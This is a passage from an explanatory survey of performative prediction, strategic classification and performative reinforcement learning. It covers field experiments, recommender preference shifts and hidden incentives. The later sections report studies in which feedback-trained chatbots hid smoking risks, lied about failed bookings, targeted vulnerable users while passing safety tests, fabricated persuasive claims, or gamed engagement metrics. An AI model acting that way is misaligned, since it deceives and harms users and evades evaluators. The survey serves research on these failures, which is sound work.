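The standard model also assumes that the institution commits to a rule and that people respond immediately. Tijana Zrnic, Eric Mazumdar, Shankar Sastry and Michael Jordan argued in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) that the order of play depends on how quickly each side adapts. If a university changes its admission rule once a decade and applicants adjust within a year, the university leads. A fraud detector that updates every hour may adapt faster than the people it monitors. Their behaviour then stays fixed long enough for the model to fit it, so in effect they lead and the institution follows.

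An institution that can choose how often it updates can therefore choose whether to lead or follow. Zrnic and her co-authors found that in some standard learning problems both sides are better off when the institution follows. In the threshold example, if everyone presented their real score, an institution that followed would choose 0.60 and make no errors, and qualified people would spend nothing on raising their scores. An institution that leads at 1.10 also makes no errors, but qualified people spend 5.5. The better outcome is fragile, because an unqualified person still gains from climbing to 0.60 unless the institution responds before the benefit arrives.

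### Is a good rule learnable?

A single threshold is easy to optimize, but more complex rules can be much harder. The 2016 paper proved that finding the most accurate classifier under strategic behaviour is NP-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. It also gave a fast algorithm for certain cost functions.

An institution that can't find the best classifier might settle for a local optimum, where changing the decision for any one set of features doesn't improve accuracy. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding a local optimum in strategic classification is also hard, even if the institution knows the correct decision for every set of features. Specifically, the problem is PLS-hard, where PLS (polynomial local search) is the class of problems that ask for a solution no small change can improve.

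The proof translates the known hard problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that moving any single node to the other group doesn't increase the total weight of the links between the groups. Each link becomes a qualified applicant whom a larger number of unqualified applicants can imitate, so accepting the qualified applicant's features would do more harm than good. The institution can only offer the qualified applicants other sets of features to move to, one for each node, and deciding which sets to accept amounts to dividing the network. Real applicants may not have such intricate options, so the proof doesn't rule out fast methods for ordinary credit scores.

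Gaming can also make a rule impossible to learn from data, however much computing power the institution has. The VC dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of people whom the rules can sort into accepted and rejected in every possible way. If this number is infinite, no amount of data guarantees a nearly optimal rule. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) constructs a class of rules on a line whose VC dimension is 1 when people stay put but infinite when everyone can move a fixed distance, however small.

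A simpler version of their construction uses the numbers 1 to n and has one rule for each subset. The rule for the subset {1, 3} accepts only the points 1.101 and 3.101, where the decimals .101 encode the subset. No two rules accept the same point, so the VC dimension is 1. If people at 1⅓, 2⅓, 3⅓ and so on can move by up to ⅓, the first and third people can reach a point that the rule for {1, 3} accepts, but the second can't. Each of the other rules also accepts exactly the people in its subset, so the rules can split n people into accepted and rejected in every possible way.

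Filmus and colleagues also identify a condition that rules out such constructions. Strategic behaviour can't make the rules unlearnable if formulas with arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms can describe both the rules and the moves available to each person. The amount of data needed depends on the number of parameters in those formulas. The condition covers linear rules, many decision trees and neural networks with common activation functions, and most standard measures of cost. It guarantees that the rule can be learned from enough data, but not that a fast algorithm can find it.

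Neural networks pose a further problem, because there is usually no formula for a person's best response to them. In *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026) search numerically for the easiest change that gets each person accepted, and assume that people don't change if the effort outweighs the benefit of acceptance. Their training method then accounts for how a small change in the network would alter these responses. Without that correction, the method becomes a version of repeated gradient descent and aims for a stable model instead of an optimal one. On common datasets with simulated gaming, the full method produced networks that were more accurate after people responded.

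### Should the institution publish its rule?

Many institutions keep their rules secret to prevent gaming. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) shows that secrecy can backfire if people try to game the rule anyway. In its model, applicants arrive one at a time, and the institution can update its classifier after each. If it hides the current classifier, applicants respond to a weighted average of past ones, as students do when they rely on previous years' admission cutoffs.

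In the worst case, hiding the classifier multiplies the number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ) or by k, depending on the circumstances. γ, between 0 and 1, measures how long people remember old classifiers, and k is the largest number of different starting points from which people can reach the same features. With γ = 0.9 the first factor is 10, and in the threshold example k is 11. Secrecy leads to more mistakes because it makes the data less informative. When the rule is public, people who can't get accepted have no reason to move, so the institution sees their real features. When people have to guess the rule, they may move to features that don't help them, and the institution can't tell what their real features were.

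This result assumes that some classifier would make no mistakes if the institution used it throughout. It also assumes that people keep gaming a rule they can't see, whereas institutions often hope secrecy will discourage gaming.

An institution can also draw its classifier at random for each applicant. In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026), the institution announces which classifier it has drawn before the applicant responds. Earlier work had shown that this is better than keeping the draw secret. With a secret draw, the institution's error rate can stay above that of the best fixed rule by a margin that never shrinks to zero.

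One of their algorithms occasionally uses a rule that accepts everyone. The applicant has no reason to change their features in that case, so the institution sees the real ones and can discard every candidate rule that would have misjudged that applicant. The rest of the time, the algorithm picks at random among the remaining rules. With 1,000 candidate rules, one of them perfect, and 10,000 applicants, it uses the accept-everyone rule about 2.6% of the time and makes on the order of 260 mistakes, ignoring constant factors. Trying the rules one by one and discarding each after its first mistake could lead to 999 mistakes.

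Randomizing doesn't always help. Hutton and colleagues proved that once there are enough applicants, the lower bound known for deterministic methods also applies to randomized ones, up to constant factors. If no candidate rule is perfect, however, a randomized method can match the best rate for learning from people who don't game the classifier. To do so, it must sometimes use a rule from outside the candidate set, such as accepting everyone.

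### A field experiment in Kenya

Lenders in Kenya use phone records to decide who gets a small digital loan, and some borrowers have learned to exploit this. In 2015 Bloomberg reported that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's algorithm and then taken $30,000 in a day. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested whether a rule designed to account for gaming works better in practice. As far as they know, theirs was the first field experiment to deploy such a rule.

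Researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid participants according to what the app predicted about them. One challenge offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that they were high earners.

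In the first stage, the researchers measured how easily people could change each behaviour. In some weeks they offered no incentives, to establish each person's normal habits. In others, they randomly assigned rewards for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. In their model, the cost of a change grows with its square, so if a behaviour has cost c and the rule pays β for each unit of it, a person changes it by β/c. The estimated costs imply that paying one cent per outgoing text produces about 29 extra texts a week, while paying one cent per outgoing call produces only about two extra calls. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

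The researchers then trained two kinds of linear rule, each using at most three behaviours. They fitted the standard rule to people's normal habits. They chose the robust rule to minimize the error expected after people responded to it, which is the Stackelberg approach. For income, the standard rule deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text, while the robust rule deducted 0.107 cents. The robust rule kept most of the weight on outgoing calls, which are harder to fake.

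In the second stage, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two rules and either kept it secret or revealed it. People who saw the rule also got a calculator that showed how their behaviour would affect their pay. This table gives the typical error (the root mean squared error) in what the app paid, averaged over all the characteristics it predicted.

| Rule | Secret | Revealed |
|---|---|---|
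| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Revealing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. The robust rule, when revealed, had an error only 9.3% higher than that of the secret standard rule. When both rules were public, the robust rule's error was 11% lower, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was smaller and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.495).

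Secrecy reduced gaming here. When people didn't know the rule, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they did. The theory of Shao and colleagues leaves out this case, in which people don't know what to imitate. But each challenge lasted only a week, while a lender's customers have years to share what they learn. The researchers also never gave anyone a secret challenge after revealing the rule for the same characteristic.

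The experiment also tested the behavioural model. The model predicted an error of $4.02 for the revealed robust rule, close to the actual $4.13. For the revealed standard rule, which was vulnerable to gaming, it predicted $7.78, far more than the actual $4.64, so people gamed that rule much less than expected. The model still ranked the two rules correctly.

Simulations based on the estimated costs suggest that retraining is a poor substitute for anticipating gaming. After about four rounds, retraining came close to the robust rule's accuracy, but then its performance got worse. For predicting intelligence, it eventually did worse than no retraining. In these simulations, people respond exactly as the model assumes, which favors the robust rule.

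The 11% advantage may overstate what a typical institution would gain. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the online appendix that they chose characteristics to predict partly because the standard and robust rules for them differed. Choosing this way tends to select cases that are sensitive to gaming. Phone use was also a weak predictor to begin with, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence.

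To use this method, an institution must also estimate the costs of manipulation, and doing so with weeks of randomized payments is expensive. As a cheaper alternative, the researchers asked 171 people, including experts and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to incentives. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, robust rules based on the guesses still predicted income substantially better than the standard rule did, but they predicted intelligence slightly worse.

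## What changes when the model is an acting policy and the environment has a memory?

A distribution map D(θ) has no delays and no memory, but some borrowers hear about a new credit score within a week and others after a year, and the cost of adapting to it depends on what they already did to suit the old one. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, therefore replace D(θ) with a transition map. It takes the latest model and the previous distribution of data, and gives the next distribution:

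dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ).

In one example, the new distribution is a blend, (1 − δ)dₜ₋₁ + δD(θₜ). A share δ of the data reflects the latest model, and the rest still reflects older ones. In another example, the population consists of several groups, and each group responds to the model from a different number of rounds ago.

With memory, the same model can face different data at different times, so stability has to involve both the model and the data. Brown and colleagues call a distribution and a model a stable pair if deploying the model leaves the distribution unchanged and no other model fits that distribution better. They define a model's long-run performative risk as its loss on the distribution that the population settles on if the institution never changes the model. Such a distribution exists if the memory fades, meaning that any two populations facing the same model become more alike each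 round.

### How memory affects retraining

Suppose that changing the model by one unit moves the next distribution by at most a, and that changing the current distribution by one unit moves the next one by at most m, where m is below 1. If the institution changes its model by one unit and then keeps it fixed, the effects add up over the following rounds to at most a + am + am² + … = a/(1 − m). This total is the sensitivity ε of the long-run distribution.

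Brown and colleagues use one number, c, for both a and m, so the long-run sensitivity is c/(1 − c). They prove that retraining converges if ρ, calculated with this sensitivity, is below 1. When β and γ are equal, this condition requires c to be below 1/2, whereas without memory any sensitivity below 1 is enough.

Their example shows that this limit is exact. Each outcome equals 1 plus c times the sum of the previous outcome and the prediction. With squared loss, retraining sets each prediction to the last outcome, which multiplies the distance from the stable model by 2c. The distance shrinks by a fifth each round at c = 0.4 and grows by a fifth at c = 0.6. The bound on the distance between stable and optimal models is still 2Lε/γ, where ε is now the long-run sensitivity.

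Memory can slow retraining without changing where it settles. If the coin moves only 20% of the way toward its full reaction to the latest forecast each round, the stable model is still 0.267, but each round removes 15% of the remaining distance instead of 75%. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes 15 rounds instead of two. A slow reaction can also prevent overshooting. With self-defeating feedback of strength 1.5, retraining diverges if the coin reacts at once, but the error halves every round if the coin moves only 20% of the way.

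Brown and colleagues added memory to the credit-scoring simulation in two ways. One version used a blend at δ = 0.7, and the other had three groups that responded at different speeds. Retraining converged much faster when applicants reacted weakly. When they reacted strongly, the models went through repeating cycles, which Brown and colleagues did not find in the memoryless version.

Farina and Perdomo make no assumption about how the past affects the data. They show that a learner with no regret does about as well, on average, as any single fixed model would have done on the same data. This is weaker than their result on stable mixtures. Redeploying an old model may not bring back its old distribution, so the guarantee covers only the sequence of models the institution used.

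### Policies that change their own environment

A credit score affects borrowers through the bank's decisions, while a robot or a driverless car acts directly. Reinforcement learning trains such agents by trial and error to collect reward. Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action. A reward k steps in the future counts gᵏ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor g is below 1.

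*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) lets both the transition probabilities and the rewards depend on the deployed policy π. For example, a driverless car may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave. A policy is performatively stable if no other policy would earn more reward in the environment that the deployed policy induces. It is performatively optimal if no other policy would earn more reward when each is evaluated in the environment it induces.

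They show the difference with a single state and two actions. Suppose the agent chooses action A with probability θ and action B otherwise. The reward is 0.5 − 0.2θ for A and 0.5 + 0.2θ for B, so choosing A more often raises the reward for B. B has the higher reward whenever θ is above 0, so retraining switches entirely to B, and the agent then receives 0.5 per step. It would average 0.525 if it chose A a quarter of the time, but an agent that treats the current rewards as fixed has no reason to do so.

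#### Occupancy measures and the penalty

To study retraining, Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. With g = 0.9, the numbers add up to 10. In the example above, a policy that chooses A a quarter of the time has an occupancy of 2.5 for A and 7.5 for B, and dividing each by 10 recovers the policy.

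This description makes the total reward linear in the occupancies, since it is the sum of each occupancy times its reward. It also gives a way to average good policies without losing reward. One good policy may always turn left and choose badly in the states on the right, while another does the reverse. An agent that mixes their choices in every state will sometimes choose badly on both sides, but averaging their occupancy measures gives a policy that is just as good. Mandal and colleagues use this property to prove that a stable policy exists whenever the environment's sensitivity to the policy is finite.

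Retraining might still fail to find the stable policy, because a linear objective has no curvature. As in the earlier linear example, a penalty supplies it. Here the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared occupancies, and it favors policies that spread their time evenly over states and actions. Let εᵣ and εₚ be the most that the rewards and the transition probabilities can change per unit of change in the occupancy measure. With S states, retraining converges to a stable policy for the penalized objective if

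λ > 12·S^(3/2)·(2εᵣ + 5Sεₚ)/(1 − g)⁴.

Changes in the transition probabilities matter more because they alter which occupancy measures are possible. The 2020 proof assumes a fixed set of candidate models, so Mandal and colleagues had to work with the dual, an equivalent problem whose set of candidates doesn't change.

The condition requires a very large λ. With 10 states, four actions, g = 0.9 and both sensitivities at only 0.001, λ must be above roughly 197,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy's total reward is at most 10. The penalty is about 250,000 even for a policy that spreads its time perfectly evenly, so the agent would converge but almost ignore the reward.

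An agent that learns from samples can observe its new environment only by acting in it, so it gets no data on states that its current policy never visits. The guarantee for learning from samples therefore assumes that each deployed policy already visits, often enough, every state and action that the next policy will use.

#### The two-agent experiment

Mandal and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated grid in which a learner guides an actor to a goal by proposing the direction of each move. A group of followers can override the proposal by majority vote, but those who intervene incur a small penalty. The followers are in effect a second agent that responds to the learner's new policy after each retraining, and a parameter sets how abruptly their choices change.

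With λ = 1, retraining converged when the followers responded smoothly but not when the sharpness of their response was 200. With the sharpness fixed at 10, retraining converged only if λ was large enough, and it converged faster at larger values. Even with only 10 states, the theorem would guarantee convergence at λ = 1 only if 2εᵣ + 50εₚ were below 0.0000003, so retraining almost certainly converged here well outside the proven range.

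### Waiting for the environment to settle

*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) studies acting policies in environments with memory. The new transition probabilities and rewards depend on the old ones as well as on the deployed policy. An agent can retrain after every round, or keep each policy for k rounds and retrain on data from the last round, when the environment has partly settled.

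For the slow coin, retraining every fifth round instead of every round cuts the error to a tenth with four retrainings instead of 15, but takes 20 rounds instead of 15. Rank and colleagues prove that, in their setting, waiting between retrainings also reduces the penalty needed for convergence, in proportion to how strongly the environment reacts to the current policy. The benefit is greatest when the environment changes slowly and no single policy has much effect.

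Waiting wastes the data from the earlier rounds, so Rank and colleagues propose a third method that uses all k rounds but takes more samples from the later ones. If k is 3 and each round supplies 1.1 times as many samples as the one before, the last batch is only 37% of the total. The theorem applies to this ratio only if the environment keeps more than about 91% of its previous character from one round to the next.

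In a similar grid simulation, the second agent moved either 50% or 15% of the way to its new response each round. The third method settled fastest in both cases even though it retrained only every third round, but it used more data each time it retrained. Rank and colleagues measured each policy's distance from the average of the last ten policies in the same run, which indicates how quickly the methods settled but not how much reward their policies earned.

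### Reaching an optimal policy

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gave the first method that provably reaches an optimal policy, rather than a stable one, in a polynomial number of steps. The method changes the current policy slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, deploys both versions, and compares the reward each receives in the environment it induces. It uses many such pairs to estimate the slope of the performative reward, including the policy's effect on its environment, and then moves the policy a small step in the direction that increases this reward.

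The proof assumes that the transition probabilities and rewards change smoothly with the policy, and that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency. The objective must also include a penalty that is strong enough relative to the environment's reaction. Under these conditions, any policy where the slope is zero is optimal for the penalized objective, so the search can't get stuck at a worse one. If the transition probabilities react too strongly to the policy, no penalty is large enough.

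Getting within τ of the optimum takes on the order of 1/τ⁴ evaluations, up to a logarithmic factor. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 for τ = 0.1 and 100 million for τ = 0.01. Each evaluation means deploying a slightly different policy and measuring its total reward after the environment has reacted. This takes far fewer resources in a simulator than with a fleet of robots working among people. In Chen and Huang's simulation, the method achieved a higher reward than repeated retraining.

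Their penalty favors randomness so strongly that the optimal policy gives every available action a positive probability in every state. A warehouse robot that can choose "drive on" would sometimes do so when a worker is in the way, unless the designer made that action unavailable in such states.

### Why early reactions can matter more than late ones

Engineers often model machines and markets as linear systems:

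xₜ₊₁ = Aₜxₜ + Buₜ + wₜ,

where x is the state, u is the controller's action and w is a random disturbance. In *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Cai, Han and Cao, 2024), the deployed policy affects the matrix Aₜ, which carries the state from one step to the next. A famous investor's strategy, for example, may change how other people trade and therefore how prices move. A deployment lasts for T steps, and the reaction at each step t has its own sensitivity εₜ.

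Cai and colleagues prove that if a weighted sum of these sensitivities is small enough, there is exactly one performatively stable policy and retraining converges to it. The weight on εₜ reflects how much a reaction at step t affects the costs of all later steps. The weights depend on whether the system is stable in the engineering sense, meaning that disturbances die out.

The reason is easiest to see when A is a single number rather than a matrix. If A is 0.9, a disturbance of size 1 adds 1, then 0.9, then 0.81 and so on to the later states. The total never exceeds 10, however early the disturbance comes, so it is enough for the sum of the sensitivities to be small. If A is 1.1, the effect grows. Over 60 steps, a disturbance at the first step adds a total of 3,035 to the later states, while one at the last step adds 1. The first sensitivity must therefore be about 3,000 times smaller than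 the last. When effects grow this way, the limit on εₜ becomes exponentially tighter the more steps remain.

Cai and colleagues simulated an investor who trades 10 stocks over 60 days. They arranged one set of sensitivities in rising, falling or random order. Their gradient method converged for all three orders when the system was stable, and also when it was neither stable nor unstable throughout. When the system was unstable, the method converged only for the rising order, in which the early reactions were the weakest. The proven condition is sufficient but not necessary, so violating it doesn't rule out a stable policy.

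### Drift from outside

When a share α of the data doesn't respond to the model, as in the mixed setting of Lee and Zrnic, each retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − α)ρ. With ρ = 1.5, the original theorem gives no guarantee, but the factor falls to 0.75 if half of the data doesn't respond.

If changes in the outside data move the stable model by at most v per round, retraining with a factor of 0.75 eventually lags it by at most about v/(1 − 0.75) = 4v. With a factor of 0.95, the lag could reach 20v. Unresponsive data also makes the optimal model easier to find. Under the mixture dominance condition of Miller and colleagues, the performative risk is convex if (1 − α)ρ is at most 1/2, so when half of the data is unresponsive, ρ can be as large as 1.

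Lee and Zrnic tested retraining on a credit dataset of 30,000 people, with simulated gaming and an outside group whose share of the data shrank over time. When the outside group changed at random every round, retraining did better the faster its share shrank. When the group stayed the same, retraining did better the longer its share stayed large, because this kept more of the data fixed.

### Several learners at once

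Each institution's environment also includes its competitors' models. Competitors react to the same data as the institution and often retrain their models at the same time.

Suppose five forecasters publish predictions for one coin, and each prediction has self-defeating feedback of 0.25, so the coin's tilt is 0.2 minus a quarter of the sum of their parameters. A single forecaster would settle quickly, but if all five start at 0 and retrain together, their successive models are 0, 0.2, −0.05, 0.263 and −0.128, and the swings keep growing. They overshoot because each forecaster corrects for the whole error as if the others would not.

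If each forecaster instead fits all the data collected so far, the models are 0, 0.2, 0.075, 0.085 and 0.087, approaching the stable value of 0.089. Fitting all past data is a no-regret method for this loss, so Farina and Perdomo's theorem for several learners applies. However, the theorem guarantees only a stable mixture.

Researchers have also begun to study settings with several acting agents. Chen and Huang mention a 2025 extension by Sahitaj and colleagues to potential games, in which a shared function tracks how much each agent gains by changing its policy. Sahitaj and colleagues, too, look for stable policies instead of optimal ones.

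### Safety constraints

The methods of Mandal, Rank, Chen and their co-authors all maximize one total reward minus a penalty, and none requires a policy to keep a separate quantity, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. Little published research seems to combine such limits with performative reinforcement learning. Recent work in the field, such as *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still focuses on stability.

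Safe reinforcement learning, a separate field, does impose limits, often on expected total cost. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes most existing methods for assuming their constraints remain valid after deployment. It proposes adjusting the constraints to a forecast of future conditions. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) takes a similar approach. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) considers abrupt changes and assumes the agent knows when they happen.

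If the policy itself causes the change, a single forecast of future conditions isn't enough, because each candidate policy may lead to different conditions. Adding a limit to ordinary retraining wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose a warehouse allows its robot one near miss a day. Retraining would choose the fastest policy that meets this limit, given how workers moved around the robot under the previous policy. The workers then adapt to the new policy, and near misses may rise above the limit. If retraining eventually reaches a stable policy, the limit holds there because the workers' behaviour no longer changes between rounds, but the robot may exceed it in any earlier round.

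## Can a learning system score better by changing its environment?

A news site can predict its readers' clicks more accurately by improving its model, or by changing its readers so that their clicks are easier to predict. If the site checks only its accuracy after deployment, it can't tell which of these happened. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in a learner's data caused by the learner's own behaviour.

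Training doesn't always reward such a shift. Retraining fits each batch of data as given, so in the coin example it doesn't reward making the coin more lopsided, and it settles at θ = 0.267. But suppose a company runs 20 forecasters, each with its own coin and a slightly different θ. Every month it replaces the worst performers with copies of the best and adds small random changes. A model with θ = 0.3 has a lower loss than the stable one because its coin is easier to guess, so the models drift towards the optimal 0.4 even if nobody at the company intends to influence the coins. At 0.4, the forecasts are miscalibrated.

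Reinforcement learning can also reward a system for changing its environment if it adds up rewards over a long interaction, because an early action may put a user in a state where later rewards come more easily. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) suggests that systems could also come to benefit from their influence if a model searches for the prediction with the best expected score, or if competition between firms favors models whose influence happens to help them.

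A learning system can change its environment even when it isn't rewarded for doing so. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses a platform that retrains a generative model on the outputs its users choose, while the users' tastes drift towards what the model shows them. The platform only fits the model to the data it receives, but the model and the users' tastes still change each other.

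### Testing for hidden incentives

Krueger and his co-authors call an incentive hidden if a training method wouldn't lead the learner to act on it, even with unlimited data. They built two small tests to find out which methods hide the incentive to shift the data.

In the first test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number removes all the randomness from the first number at the next step. If the first number has a variance of 1, predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces it by 1 at the next step.

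The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting instead of cooperating always gains 1/2 immediately but loses 1 at the next step. An agent that always defects therefore gets −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Training counts only the immediate reward, so the agent should learn to defect. If it cooperates, it has picked up the incentive to influence its own future.

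Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which resembles the company with 20 coins. It trains several learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies their learning rates. The learners often failed when the population was large, even though the performance measure hadn't changed. More frequent replacement also made failure more common.

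Even without a population, a short-sighted learner can fail. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, and here the agent usually chose the action with the higher estimate. In three of five runs, it went on cooperating 80–90% of the time. The agent mostly repeats its last move, so its defections usually follow defections and pay −1/2, while its cooperative moves usually follow cooperation and pay 0, which makes cooperation look better than it is. So counting only immediate rewards doesn't guarantee that a learner ignores its influence on later data.

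As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner improves its environment, the next learner placed there gets the benefit. Context swapping reduced failures to near the ordinary level in both tests, although agents in small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

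Context swapping did not work well in a larger simulation of a news recommender, in which showing users an article increased their interest in its topic and users who disliked their recommendations used the site less. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. Some shift is inevitable in this simulation, so population-based training accounts only for the extra shift. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training added to the shift only at accuracies above about 60%, which suggests that weaker recommenders couldn't exploit the incentive.

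### Recommenders that move preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared a recommender that maximized immediate engagement with one that used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over the whole interaction. Some tastes make their simulated users' choices more predictable, so a recommender can gain engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

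They also scored the chosen items by the tastes users had at the start and by the tastes users would have developed with random recommendations. The penalized recommenders maximized an equally weighted sum of all three scores.

| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
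| Immediate, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender raised engagement by 31%, but the items it chose had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. The short-sighted recommender also changed users' tastes, though less. Adding the penalty to the long-term recommender reduced its engagement by about 30% and largely prevented the unwanted shift in tastes.

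A real platform would have to predict how tastes would change under a recommender it hasn't deployed. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a model of the users on records of the users' past choices. A penalized recommender trained on this model did almost as well as one trained on the simulated users themselves, with its three scores totaling 15.52 instead of 16.05. The user model overestimated the total for the unpenalized long-term recommender, giving 8.91 instead of the true 6.33, but it still ranked the penalized one higher.

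The researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation, so it doesn't show how often real platforms have this incentive. Besides reducing engagement, the penalty discourages changes in taste that users might welcome.

### Chatbots trained on users' reactions

A chatbot can influence the person who rates it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with a safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and repeatedly updated it on its best- and worst-rated conversations.

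In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users tried it. In another setting, where its booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

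In the smoking example, the chatbot changes what users do, and their later ratings reflect the change. When it lies about a booking, it exploits users' inability to see the error. In a third setting, modelled on therapy, it gives a single reply that endorses what the user already wants to do. Only in the smoking example does the chatbot clearly raise its score by changing the environment, but all three behaviours come from optimizing users' reactions.

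Manipulation can also be selective. In the therapy setting, the researchers had only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when these were just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement while advising everyone else properly. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

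Mixing safety data into training helped little, even when it made up 75% of the data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better but could backfire. For example, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) found that such results depend heavily on the setting. They trained 11 models of different sizes, with half of the users susceptible. Larger models singled out susceptible users for harm less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size), but more in the settings involving advice about new harmful behaviour (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72). One reason is that models in the therapy setting could also get high ratings with safe replies.

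The training method also matters. Williams and colleagues picked the conversations with the most extreme ratings from a large pool, so even a rare harmful reply could shape the next model. Eshuijs and colleagues compared a few replies to the same prompt, which mostly reinforces what a model already tends to say. Earlier safety training therefore protects a model more under their method.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model directly for changing a listener's mind. The model played a prosecutor in historical London trials and tried to persuade a simulated juror to convict. Before training, a small model raised a sceptical juror's belief in guilt by an average of 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. After training, it raised that belief by an average of 0.86. Training also increased the number of invented claims per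 trial from about one to more than six. Some of these were mistakes rather than lies, since later versions of the model were worse at recognizing claims that the evidence didn't support.

Honest methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward didn't distinguish them from fabrication. The best compromise that Wei and colleagues found combined guidance on acceptable strategies, a few honest examples and a penalty for misconduct.

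#### Training on real users

All these experiments used simulated people, but companies also optimize chatbots on the reactions of real ones. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 rounds of improving a model for social engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Engagement grew over nine months, but we can't tell from that alone whether the conversations improved or the users changed. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a language model can change which tasks its users attempt, which makes the two explanations even harder to separate.

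*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a trial, with at least a million prompts per version, in which a chatbot trained to attract "Love" reactions received more of them. The most heavily optimized version also began to end conversations unnecessarily. It seems to have exploited the measure, and this doesn't show that users' preferences changed.

OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when an update made its GPT‑4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company says it believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give long-term satisfaction more weight.

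Long-term feedback can catch flattery that users later regret, but it also rewards the model for making users easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) finds that choosing the time horizon can only partly reduce unwanted influence. It compares eight definitions of what an AI should aim for when people's preferences can change. Each one either tends to allow unwanted influence or is too cautious.

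In the formal model of *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), users warned to suspect flattery are much less likely to spiral into false beliefs, but some still do.

### Paying a forecaster whose forecast matters

A scoring rule assigns a score based on the forecast and the outcome. It is strictly proper if only an honest forecast earns the highest expected score, assuming the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that such rules can reward manipulation when the forecast affects the outcome.

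Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and the true probability is then R = 0.3 + 0.5p. The only honest forecast is 60%, because it is the only one that equals the probability it produces. Under squared error, the expected loss is

(p − R)² + R(1 − R).

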